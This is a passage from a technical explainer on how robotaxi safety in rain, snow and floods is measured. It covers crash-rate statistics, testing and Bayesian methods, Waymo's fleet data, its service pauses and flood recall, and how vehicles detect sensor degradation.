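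Human crash rates are uncertain because people do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that counting unreported crashes would double the rate, from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A robotaxi operator that logs every minor collision would look unfairly bad compared with the lower figure.

A developer who infers a death rate from a crash rate has to assume that the same share of crashes is fatal. Snow may change that share in either direction. Many winter crashes are slow slides into a kerb or another car. A fleet that drives slowly enough to avoid them could have a very low crash rate but still occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian in falling snow, and a larger share of its crashes would then be deadly.

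Near misses are more common still, but snow distorts the usual ways of counting them. Developers often look for hard braking. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car's tyres can slow it by only about 2 metres per second squared. If developers set the threshold at 4, they would record no hard braking on some of the most dangerous roads the car drives.

Extreme-value methods extrapolate from near misses to collisions. Suppose a car comes within two seconds of a collision in one encounter in 1,000, and within 1.5 seconds in one in 10,000. If each further half-second also cuts the frequency by a factor of ten, the car will collide in one encounter in 10 million. The method can estimate how often collisions happen from a modest amount of driving when they are the extreme end of the same process that causes near misses.

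That assumption is reasonable for a car that follows others a little too closely, but much weaker for a car that fails to detect someone. A pedestrian hidden by snow does not produce a series of shrinking margins to extrapolate from. If the margins come from the car's own sensor logs, the pedestrian does not appear in them until the impact, if at all. Ice can also remove a comfortable margin suddenly, when the wheels lock.

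### Choosing harder tests

Testers can select dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with ordinary driving and found that neither is always better. Selected scenarios help most when failures are concentrated in a type of situation that is rare on the road but makes up a large share of the tests.

Suppose a car has a fault that appears in one snow scenario in 200, and the developer can run 10,000 tests. If the tests match ordinary driving, with snow in 1% of them, 100 involve snow, and there is a 61% chance that none reveals the fault. If the developer instead divides the tests equally among 20 types of scenario, including snow, 500 involve snow, and the chance of missing the fault falls to 8%.

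Finding faults is different from estimating how often they cause harm. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every winter.

Importance sampling estimates a real-world failure rate from selected tests. The tester weights each failure by how often its scenario occurs in reality, divided by how often it occurs in the tests. If a pedestrian steps out during a squall once in 10,000 real snow encounters but in half of the tests, each failure in that scenario counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. A few thousand simulations can then estimate a rate that would otherwise take millions to estimate.

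To estimate the failure rate from simulation, the tester has to know how often each combination of hazards occurs on real roads. Weather stations record snowfall, but hardly anyone records how often wet snow, worn markings, a half-cleared crossing and a pedestrian in a white coat occur together. If that combination is ten times as common as the tester assumes, it contributes ten times as much to the real failure rate as estimated. The estimate also omits any hazard that the simulator leaves out, such as slush on the lens.

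Zhao and colleagues also proposed a check on the simulator. In their worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is too large to conclude with 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. An improved simulator, with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%), passes the check.

The check works much less well for rare events, so for snow it is more useful for rejecting a bad simulator than for approving a good one. If the real sample contains no failures, a simulator that produces none will appear accurate, even if it omits the conditions that cause them. A tolerance of two percentage points is also far larger than a death rate of about one per 100 million miles.

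### Starting with some confidence

The RAND calculation leaves out everything a developer knew before the test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior probability, which the driving evidence then raises or lowers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They found that if an assessor is already 90% confident that a vehicle has a hundredth of the fatality rate of human driving, the requirement falls from 275 million fatality-free miles to 69 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it rises to 476 million.

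The researchers assume the least favourable case that fits the assessor's stated belief, in which the vehicle either just meets its goal or is only slightly worse than people. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the vehicle meets its goal has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence takes odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to roughly double the starting odds. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which the clean miles must multiply by 171 to reach the same level. From even odds, the same formula gives about 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's answer.

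The 90% confidence has to apply to driving in snow. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come partly from simple backup systems that bring the vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can check these more thoroughly than a neural network. This is persuasive for dry roads, but on ice engineers can verify only that the backup system will apply the brakes, not that the tyres will grip. A developer with an excellent record in Phoenix and one winter in Michigan might put its confidence in snow at only about 50%, and the Bayesian method would then save almost no test miles.

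### Borrowing miles from other cities and versions

A developer could also count miles driven elsewhere. Waymo's spokesperson told Westword that "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet", whether it drives through snowstorms in Minneapolis or freezing temperatures in Florida. This is plausible for learning, since the cars share software, but it does not follow that a mile driven without incident in Florida is evidence of how safely the cars drive in a Minneapolis snowstorm.

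Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculated how much a vehicle's safety record in one city can count as evidence of its safety in another. They noted that the failure rate might differ because the climate changes, or because the vehicle is tested in summer for the following winter. In their example, the vehicle has already driven 69 million clean miles in City A, enough to show that it is no more deadly there than human drivers. The number of extra clean miles it needs in City B depends on how confident the assessor is that it is at least as safe in B as in A.

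| Confidence that B is no more dangerous than A | Extra clean miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |
| 10% or less | No amount is enough under this method |

A doubt of just 1% adds 19 million miles to the requirement. If city A is sunny and city B is snowy, few assessors could claim even 80% confidence, because both the sensors and the tyres work less well in snow. Pooling miles from two snowy cities is easier to defend, provided they get the same kind of snow.

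Zhao and colleagues found that a longer clean record in City A can eventually increase the miles required in City B. At first, more clean miles in A are evidence that the vehicle is safe in both cities. After a very long clean run, however, it becomes more plausible that A is unusually easy. A developer with hundreds of millions of clean miles in sunny cities should therefore be careful about treating the next hundred million as evidence about snow.

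The same calculation applies to software versions, with the old version as A and the new one as B. A retrained perception network may fail in different weather from its predecessor, as the tests of three camera detectors suggested, so after a January update a developer might not be able to simply add December's snow miles to February's. The developer could freeze the perception software from November to March and count the whole winter towards a single version. But the cars would then go without improvements that might have made them safer, and the developer would have to interrupt the count to fix any fault too dangerous to leave until spring.

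## What fleets on the road show, and what they leave out

Commercial fleets build up miles much faster than test cars. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, about 50 million of them since the end of March. With that many miles, researchers could answer questions about rain that they can't answer from test driving, if they knew how many of the miles were wet. But the operator decides which storms its cars drive in, while the human crash figures include every storm that anyone drove in.

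### How much bad weather raises human crash risk

American mileage statistics are mostly annual totals for a city or a class of road, so researchers can't easily calculate a human crash rate for rain. Crash reports do record the state of the road. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted about 900,000 crash involvements of human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, leaving out motorways. Wet roads accounted for 4.9% of them. What this implies about risk depends on an assumption about mileage:

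| Assumed share of miles driven on wet roads | Crash rate on wet roads, compared with dry roads |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6 times as high |
| 3% | 1.7 times as high |
| 5% | About the same |

All of these shares are plausible for a group of mostly dry cities, so the same crash records are consistent with either a large effect of rain or no effect.

*Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) estimates the risk in adverse weather at 1.8 times the baseline, and at 3.8 times for adverse weather at night. It uses 213,003 records from the federal Crash Report Sampling System, a sample of crashes reported to the police. The sample doesn't include trips that ended safely, so on its own it can't show whether a condition is dangerous or just common. About 23% of the crashes in the paper happened in adverse weather, whereas the Federal Highway Administration's figure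 of 740,000 bad-weather crashes a year is only about 12% of the 5.9 million police-recorded U.S. crashes in 2022. Different sampling weights or a broader definition of adverse weather could explain the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to use the 1.8 figure as a benchmark.

In official figures, crashes in bad weather make up about 12% of all crashes but only 9% of fatal ones. This suggests that they are slightly milder than other crashes, perhaps because drivers slow down.

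People also drive less in bad weather. *Weather-Related Crash Risk Forecasting* (2026) cites research in which rain raised crash rates, and other research suggesting that cancelled and postponed trips can reduce the number of crashes. Both effects can occur in the same storm. If snow doubles the crash risk per mile but keeps 60% of traffic off the road, a city has 20% fewer crashes that day.

Drivers who stay home when it snows are probably not a random sample. The human crash rate in snow covers only the people who went out in it, who may be more experienced than average or may have had no choice. To make snowy roads safer, a robotaxi has to crash less often than those drivers, and they could be a harder standard than the average driver on a clear day.

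### Driverless and human crash rates

Waymo's safety dashboard compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. These are the rates per million miles up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

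The company takes its figures for human drivers from police reports and mileage in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes.

None of these results is broken down by weather. Waymo argues that comparing drivers in the same places implicitly accounts for many differences in conditions. For weather, that works only if the taxis and other vehicles are on the road during the same showers. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in the data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own figures nor the human ones include driving in snow. It adds that a lack of detailed human mileage often prevents finer comparisons. The human mileage it uses is an annual average, so the comparison can't be adjusted for the time of day or for an hour of rain.

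The IIHS study is a useful independent check on the overall result. Teoh and his colleagues read the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, after a crash involving an automated driving system (ADS). They judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Two of the 64 happened on wet roads.

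Teoh and colleagues warn against reading these shares as relative risks, since they had no mileage by road condition. Per million total miles, wet and dry, Waymo had 0.04 wet-road crashes and human drivers had 0.20. If both did the same share of their driving on wet roads, Waymo's crash rate there was about 80% lower. If Waymo's share was only a fifth of the human share, the two rates were equal.

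A fivefold difference seems too large for storm pauses alone to produce. Geography would add to it, because just over half of Waymo's driverless miles in 2024 were in Phoenix, where rain is rare. The result is encouraging about rain, but it rests on two crashes, so chance matters even more than geography. Assuming equal exposure, the 95% range for the reduction runs from 28% to 98%.

Some of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers may also be harder to keep in snow. Its dashboard shows two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, against an expected 72 for human drivers over the same distance. Sliding off an icy bend is a single-vehicle crash, and Waymo's cars have driven on very little ice. The advantage is smaller in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars were hit from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes and ran into the vehicle ahead in two.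 On a slippery road, a taxi that stops correctly for a pedestrian may be hit by a driver behind who can't stop.

The federal reports cover other companies too. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) combined duplicate reports into 1,477 ADS crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. Rain was falling in 54 of them and the road was wet in 81, so counting only crashes in falling rain would miss at least 27 on wet roads. The paper's table has no category for snow, but only four crashes are listed under "other" weather, so at most four could have happened in falling snow. Fleets that hardly drive in snow would be expected to have few crashes in it, however well or badly they handle it.

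### The 2024 finding about rain

The best-known claim that automated cars do better than people in rain comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 Californian crashes of vehicles with an ADS to five crashes of ordinary cars at the same or a similar location, on the same day of the week and at a similar time of day. After adjusting for other features of the crashes, the odds of rain were 0.335 times as high in the ADS crashes as in the human ones, with a 95% range of 0.195 to 0.577. They interpreted this as a lower likelihood of an ADS crash in rain, and suggested that radar and combined sensors were the reason.

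Both groups in this study consist entirely of crashes. The odds that a crash happened in rain depend on how much of the driving was in rain as well as on how dangerous the rain was:

odds of rain among crashes = (miles in rain × crash rate in rain) / (dry miles × dry crash rate)

In its simplest form, the odds ratio divides this figure for the ADS vehicles by the same figure for human drivers. It is therefore the product of two ratios, one comparing the share of driving each group did in rain and the other comparing how much rain raised each group's crash rate. If the ADS vehicles did a third as large a share of their driving in rain as human drivers did, the odds ratio would be about 0.33 even if rain raised both groups' crash rates by the same factor.

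The matching doesn't remove this problem, because it controlled for the day of the week and the hour but not the date. A test car's crash on a dry Tuesday morning could be paired with human drivers' crashes on wet Tuesday mornings. Test programmes can also choose which days to drive, so they can avoid bad weather.

If automated and human-driven vehicles instead had equal exposure to rain, and rain makes people crash 1.5 times as often, an odds ratio of 0.335 would mean that the automated vehicles crashed half as often in rain as in dry weather. Good radar might remove almost all the added risk of rain, but it is hard to see how rain could make driving safer than it is in dry weather. A likelier explanation for at least part of the result is that the automated vehicles did less of their driving in rain.

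The paper's unadjusted figures appear less favourable to automated vehicles, with 11% of their crashes happening in rain, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes. But the 11% combines ADS vehicles with cars that had Level 2 driver assistance, which people drive on motorways in all sorts of weather. The share of crashes in rain was 13.65 percentage points higher for the Level 2 cars than for the ADS vehicles, which implies about 4% to 5% for the ADS vehicles, close to the human figure. The large advantage in rain therefore appears only after matching and adjustment.

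The wider dataset also includes crashes that happened while a person was driving the ADS vehicle. Of the 67 crashes in which an ADS vehicle rear-ended an ordinary car, 72% happened in manual mode. Abdel-Aty and Ding used the best records available at the time, but they acknowledged that large differences in exposure ruled out a direct comparison of crash risk. Their rain figure therefore doesn't measure the relative risk of driving in rain.

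*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) addresses a narrower question than earlier work. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles and human drivers between 2021 and 2024, using reports from every company that files them. Two differences held in every version of the analysis. Driverless vehicles had smaller shares of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. Neither result concerns weather. The comparison doesn't need mileage data, but for that reason it can't show whether driverless vehicles crash more or less often than people. Jang doesn't try to reconcile it with the 2024 study.

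### What a fleet misses by stopping in storms

A fleet that parks during storms has no crashes in them, but the human crash rate it is compared with includes people who kept driving. This biases the comparison in the fleet's favour, though less than one might expect.

Avoiding storms can't account for much of Waymo's lower crash rate in sunny cities. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 12 in storms, while the fleet has 1.28 in ordinary weather and never drives in storms. In a city where 1% of human miles are in storms, the human average is 4.08, and the fleet's rate is 68.6% lower. If storms were excluded from the human figures too, the fleet's rate would still be 68% lower.

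The bias grows with the share of human miles driven in bad weather. If 10% of human miles were in snow with the same threefold risk, the human average would be 4.8 and the same fleet would look 73% safer, without having driven in snow. A company that expands into colder cities but stays off the roads in winter weather could therefore report a growing safety advantage even if its cars hadn't changed.

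The record has no estimate of the fleet's own crash rate in storms. The invented fleet's published figures would be the same whether that rate was 2 or 200.

When an operator recalls its cars because a storm is forecast, its data exclude the hours just before the storm as well as the storm itself. Demand for taxis may rise in light rain, so a fleet could drive more than usual in drizzle and not at all in downpours. Most of its wet miles would then come from easy conditions. If Waymo puts human drivers back behind the wheel for its first snowfalls, those miles will not appear in its dashboard, which counts only driving without a human driver.

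When robotaxis pause service, some passengers will wait, but others will drive or call a taxi with a human driver, and any crashes they have will be counted as human-driver crashes. If a pause shifts 10,000 five-mile trips to human drivers at 12 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes is 0.6. Nobody knows how many crashes the robotaxis would have had on the same trips, so we can't tell whether the pause made the city safer.

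### Denver's first winter

Waymo began offering public rides in Denver on 1 September 2026. According to *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026), the service opened with "dozens" of cars covering 60 square miles, and the company was gradually admitting riders from a waiting list of tens of thousands. The cars are Waymo's newest model, the Ojai, which has lidar, radar, 13 cameras and improved cleaning equipment intended for snow.

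Prentzel's label "all-weather" describes the car, not the service's operational design domain (ODD). The company opened the service in autumn, which shows that it was satisfied with its cars in early autumn conditions. It had done little to prepare for snow in Denver itself, because the winter when it mapped the city was so warm and dry.

The public mileage figures stop in June, two months before the Denver opening, so they include no passenger trips in snow there. They include none in Detroit either, where Waymo's cars began driving with nobody at the wheel in October. The data for January to March 2027 will be the first to cover midwinter in either city.

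Even then, Denver may be slow to appear in the crash rates. The dashboard charts only cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison, and the lowest total so far is Atlanta's 8.6 million. If Denver has 60 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, the fleet will need more than two and a half years to reach that total. In 20 snowy days it would cover 180,000 miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, one would expect about 0.7 crashes in 180,000 miles, so a winter with no crashes on snowy days would be unsurprising.

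In the first winter, local people will learn more from an operator's service decisions than from its crashes. They will be able to see whether the cars run while snow is falling, whether they return before the side streets are clear, and whether anyone is behind the wheel. If a service carries paying passengers over packed snow for 50 hours, that is evidence of its operator's confidence, but 50 hours are far too few to show that it is safe.

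### How to read a service pause

An operator that withdraws its cars reveals something about where it believes their limits are, and it has seen far more of the evidence than anyone outside. But companies stop for different reasons, and the reason affects what an outsider can infer. Waymo's recent pauses show the range:

| When | Where | What prompted the pause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | A flash-flood warning that morning |
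| May 2026 | Atlanta | A flash flood that had already stranded cars |
| May 2026 | Austin, Dallas and Houston | Severe weather, soon after the Atlanta flood |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco | Flooded streets on which cars had already got stuck |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast storms and exceptional tides |

All five pauses involved floods or the threat of them. None shows that the cars' sensors failed in ordinary rain, and Waymo's cars could stop for floods and still handle rain as the company claims. Under SAE International's definition, a Level 5 vehicle may also stop for flooded roads, so these pauses would count against a claim to Level 5 only where they covered roads that people could still reasonably drive on.

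The Atlanta pause came closest to an admission of a technical limit. AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reported that more than two inches of rain fell during one afternoon's rush hour, but the service stayed shut for a week. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* linked the shutdown to concern that the cars might try to drive on flooded roads, a known software problem the company was still working on. The length of the pause therefore depended on the software as well as the weather. WSB-TV quoted a more general explanation from Waymo, which said it monitors the weather in every city and aims to return "as soon as it's safe and reliable".

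In December 2025, Waymo paused service because of an official warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. On 18 November 2026, it kept running until cars got stuck and, as Campbell reported, caused traffic jams. Within days, it announced the next pause in advance. Two decisions in one week are too few to tell whether Waymo had become more cautious after the incident or the second forecast was worse.

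The pause that began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November is the most relevant to Level 5. According to ABC News, the next storm was due on Tuesday, and the highest tides on Tuesday and Wednesday. City officials were asking people to avoid non-essential travel, which Waymo gave as one of its reasons for the pause. But the mayor, Daniel Lurie, advised residents to "use Monday to get your errands and holiday travel done". So for at least part of that day, the city considered the roads fit for ordinary drivers while the robotaxis were out of service.

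Waymo's pause doesn't prove that its cars couldn't have handled the storm. Waymo described the decision as proactive, whereas *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reported the mayor's announcement that the company had agreed to stop. An operator might agree in order to keep streets clear for emergency crews or to stay on good terms with the city. Outsiders could learn much more from a pause if the company named the condition that triggered it, such as a forecast rainfall intensity or a depth of standing water, and then recorded whether that condition occurred.

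With enough of these records, analysts could score the forecasts by counting two kinds of error: pauses followed by harmless drizzle, which interrupt service needlessly, and storms that catch the fleet on the road, which reduce safety. An operator can make one error less common by changing how bad a forecast has to be before it recalls the cars, but the other then becomes more common. If both fall from one winter to the next, either the forecasts or the vehicles have improved.

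### What operators could publish

A few figures would make fleet records much more useful as evidence about safety in bad weather. The companies must already have most of them, because they need to track the weather to keep their vehicles within operating limits.

| Measure | What it would reveal | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles by weather and road surface | Crash rates in rain and snow | Waymo publishes miles by city, with no split by weather |
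| Share of hours in service, overall and in bad weather | How much driveable weather the ODD leaves out | Operators announce individual pauses, which local news outlets report |
| Weather-related stops per 1,000 miles | How often weather catches cars on the road | EU rules make vehicles record such stops; US federal reports cover crashes |
| Crashes by weather and road surface | The numerator for a crash rate | NHTSA, from the companies' reports |

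Mileage is the most valuable item on the list, and for rain it would be useful immediately. If 3% of Waymo's 271.3 million miles were in rain, its cars have driven about 8 million rainy miles without a human driver. Over that distance, they would have been in about 31 crashes with injuries at the human benchmark rate for all weather, and between five and six at their own average rate. That difference is large enough to detect with the miles already driven. The 3% is a guess, but Waymo can replace it with the real figure.

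The company could compare its cars in rain with the same cars on dry days, in the same districts and at the same hours, without waiting for better data on human drivers. The result would show how much rain raises the risk for a robotaxi, which the 2024 study couldn't isolate. The company still lacks the miles to make the same comparison for snow.

Companies would need agreed weather classes to report mileage by weather. Otherwise, each would draw the line between light and heavy rain where it made its own record look best. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's rainfall classes would be a adequate starting point, with "heavy" split into several bands. Falling snow and snow on the road need separate entries, because driving on packed snow under a clear sky would otherwise count as clear-weather mileage.

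In the meantime, outsiders can roughly estimate how far Waymo's cars drive in rain. Successive updates of the company's dashboard show how many miles the cars drove in each city each quarter, and weather stations record what share of the hours were wet. Multiplying the miles by that share gives the distance driven in rain, assuming the cars drive as much per hour in rain as in dry weather. If the fleet parks during downpours, the estimate will be too high and the crash rate calculated from it will be too low.

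This isn't possible for other American robotaxi companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo releases its driverless mileage. The researchers want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. Adding weather to those reports would be a modest extension of the proposal.

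Jang's paper suggests a way to compare vehicles without the missing mileage data. Its method, quasi-induced exposure, compares how often a group of vehicles strikes others in rear-end crashes with how often it is struck. The method assumes that how often a group is struck depends mostly on how much it drives, so the number of struck vehicles can substitute for mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck, compared with 1.0 for human drivers.

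Researchers could calculate the same ratio separately for dry, wet and snowy roads, using existing federal reports. A sharp rise on wet roads would suggest that the vehicles were misjudging their stopping distance. However, a robotaxi that brakes abruptly on a slippery street gets hit more often, which lowers its ratio and makes it look better, and snow would worsen this bias. The four years of reports would also give no estimate for snow and only an imprecise one for rain, because they include just 81 wet-road crashes of all types.

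A fleet's availability over a whole year can look high even if it rarely runs in snow. Suppose a city has 120 hours of snow in a year, and its robotaxis run through 20 of them and close for the other 100. They are available for 98.9% of the year but only 17% of the snowy hours. Comparing them with ordinary traffic would be better still. If road sensors count 80% of the usual number of cars during a snowfall while all the robotaxis are in the depot, most people evidently found those hours driveable. The total of such hours over a winter would be a fair measure of how far a Level 4 service is from the all-weather driving that defines Level 5.

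Operators could improve any one of these figures by making another worse. A company can raise its availability by sending cars out in snow they can't handle, or reduce its weather-related stops by suspending service as soon as it starts snowing. Regulators would therefore need all the figures for the same city and winter. They would also need the location of every stop, to distinguish a taxi that waits out a squall in a car park from one that blocks a junction.

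## Failures in bad weather and the systems meant to catch them

An operator can keep its cars in the depot when forecasters predict a storm, but a car already on the road has to detect for itself when conditions become too bad. Degradation detection monitors whether the sensors still work well enough. Operational design domain (ODD) monitoring compares the weather and the road with the limits set in the ODD. A car needs both, because slush can block a camera's view in weather that is inside the ODD, and a flooded street can be outside the ODD while every sensor works.

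### How a vehicle judges that conditions are too bad

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked sensors | Software looks for parts of an image that stay the same while the car moves, or lidar echoes from a few centimetres away | A thin, even film that blurs the whole view |
| Visibility | Software compares how far the sensors detect familiar objects with how far they usually do | Loss of range on a road with no familiar objects |
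| Friction | Software measures wheel slip, or judges the surface from camera images | Ice that the car has not reached or that looks like wet asphalt |
| Model uncertainty | Several neural networks process the same scene, and software measures how much they disagree | Mistakes that all the networks share |
| Forecasts and fleet reports | The operator combines weather alerts with reports from its other cars | A sudden local storm |

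A self-driving car can estimate visibility from the contrast of a mapped building. If a building 60 metres away keeps 30% of its clear-air contrast, the extinction coefficient is about 0.02 per metre and visibility is about 150 metres. This works only if the car has an unobstructed view of an object whose distance and normal appearance are known. A large, pale building is also much easier to detect than a pedestrian in a dark coat, so the car must still estimate how the loss of contrast affects its ability to detect pedestrians.

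Wheel slip reveals the grip only of the road already under the car, so Yang and colleagues used a vision-language model to classify the road ahead from a camera image every two seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. The model had to classify the surface as dry, wet or snow (which included slush), and the weather as clear, heavy rain or dense fog. It had no category for ice or falling snow. It would have to label black ice "dry" or "wet", and the car would then assume at least twice as much grip as snow provides.

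Comparing the outputs of different kinds of sensor can reveal missed objects that a detector's own confidence scores cannot. For example, if the radar is tracking a car 80 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing there, one of them is wrong.

Every check also needs a threshold. Suppose software checks a camera ten times a second and wrongly reports a blockage in 1% of the checks, which would produce 360 false alarms an hour. If the software waits for three reports in a row, and the errors are independent, the rate falls to about one false alarm in 28 hours, but detection takes 0.2 seconds longer. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would still have about 360 false alarms a day. In practice there would be more, because low sun can cause errors in many images in a row. Developers therefore have good reason to make the software wait longer, but during that wait the car keeps moving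 with a camera that may be blocked.

### The time budget

After the first measurable sign of trouble, the car has to recognise the problem, confirm it and begin to slow down before its stopping distance exceeds the distance at which it detects hazards.

Suppose a taxi travelling at 50 km/h on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2 needs 56 metres to stop. A squall cuts its detection range steadily from 100 metres to 40 metres over 30 seconds, and the range falls below the stopping distance after 22 seconds. If the taxi starts braking by then, even gently, it can slow down fast enough to keep its stopping distance within its range. But if it averages visibility over one minute and reacts only at the end of that minute, it drives for 38 seconds, or about 530 metres, too fast to stop for a pedestrian.

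Slush from a passing lorry can cover a lens instantly. The car then depends on its other sensors, its record of where other road users were a moment earlier, and the safety margin it had before the slush hit.

The taxi can slow down in seconds, but it may need minutes to find a safe place to stop, and the weather may keep getting worse in that time. If its sensing range shrinks to 15 metres on the way to the kerb, it can travel at no more than about 24 km/h on that snow.

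### Why stopping is also a risk

A stationary car on a snowy road is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Suppose a driver approaching at 50 km/h can see 50 metres ahead, takes 1.5 seconds to react and needs about 70 metres to stop on the snow. If a taxi has stopped in the lane, the driver will hit it at about 32 km/h. If the taxi is moving at 20 km/h instead, the driver only has to slow by 30 km/h to match its speed. The gap shrinks by about 30 metres while the driver reacts and brakes, so the cars do not collide.

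In this example, creeping towards a side street is safer than stopping in the lane, as long as the taxi can still detect what is in front of it. If it can't, creeping endangers pedestrians, and stopping may be less dangerous. Hazard lights help in either case, though snow may hide them.

A taxi that stops in a lane for one minute while a camera clears poses much less risk than one that waits an hour for a recovery crew. A test that checks only whether the car stops leaves out most of that risk. It should also cover where the car stops, how long it stays there and whether other drivers can see it in time to avoid it.

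### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected the water and classed it as potentially impassable, then "proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

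Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, which meant they might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

In its filing, Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the defect to the lack of a rule requiring the car to stop for water in its path. That would fit what happened, but the filing does not confirm it.

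A self-driving car should slow down for a puddle, because stopping for every one on a fast road would cause rear-end crashes. But slowing down is not enough in deeper water. A watertight two-tonne car with a floor area of eight square metres floats when the water is 25 centimetres above its floor. At half that height, the water supports half the car's weight, so the tyres lose half their grip and a current can push the car sideways however slowly the car is moving.

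Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of muddy water but not the road beneath it. A car with a detailed map could estimate the depth by subtracting the mapped height of the road from the height of the waterline, but the estimate would be wrong if the flood had washed the road away. A car that cannot estimate depth must either risk driving into deep water or avoid water shallow enough to cross.

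On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Because Waymo owns all the cars, it could apply this interim remedy to the whole fleet that same day.

As Waymo described it, the interim remedy reduced how often cars encountered floods but not how likely they were to keep going when they did. A car that met an unexpected flood could still drive into it, as the San Antonio car had, so the remedy depended on how well Waymo knew where the floods were.

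### The storm in Atlanta

A month later, on 20 May, an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to prepare its cars for bad weather, but it told TechCrunch that so much rain fell so quickly that the car was stuck before any alert came, according to Carscoops.

Accounts of the car's behaviour differ. Claims Journal (2026) reported that it drove into the flooded road and got stuck. Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", as quoted in *Waymo expands pause to four cities as robotaxis keep driving into floods* (O'Kane, 2026). Both could be true if the car stopped after entering the water. The difference matters because the software would have succeeded only if it had stopped the car at the edge.

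Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta newspaper AJC, was a passenger in a second car. Her commute normally takes 20 minutes but took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times, AJC (2026) reported. She told a local television station that the car got past one pool of water but then slowed less than she expected for another and hit it, according to The Washington Times (2026). The second pool was not especially deep. Waymo said that only one car in the city needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were delayed, AJC reported.

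It is unclear whether the software patch failed, although The Next Web concluded that it "didn't work". The interim remedy restricted driving near faster roads that might flood, and the street in Midtown Atlanta may not have counted as one. But the events in Atlanta showed that official alerts are too slow to be the main protection against flash floods. Once a car's sensors have detected water on a street, they provide better information about that street than any forecast, and the car has to be able to act on it.

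### The final remedy and San Francisco

In early May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required the company to describe that remedy in an amended report. An adequate description would have to cover how the car judges water depth, when it stops and where it goes next.

At about 10:20 a.m. on 18 November, the day of the San Francisco strandings that Campbell reported for Engadget, a Waymo car was standing at Oak and Cole streets, where water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes. The car had stopped short of the spouting water but was blocking one of the few lanes other drivers could use, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists another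 disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

A passenger posted that he had spent an hour and a half travelling from North Beach to Mission Bay. His car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach the company's support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling at once.

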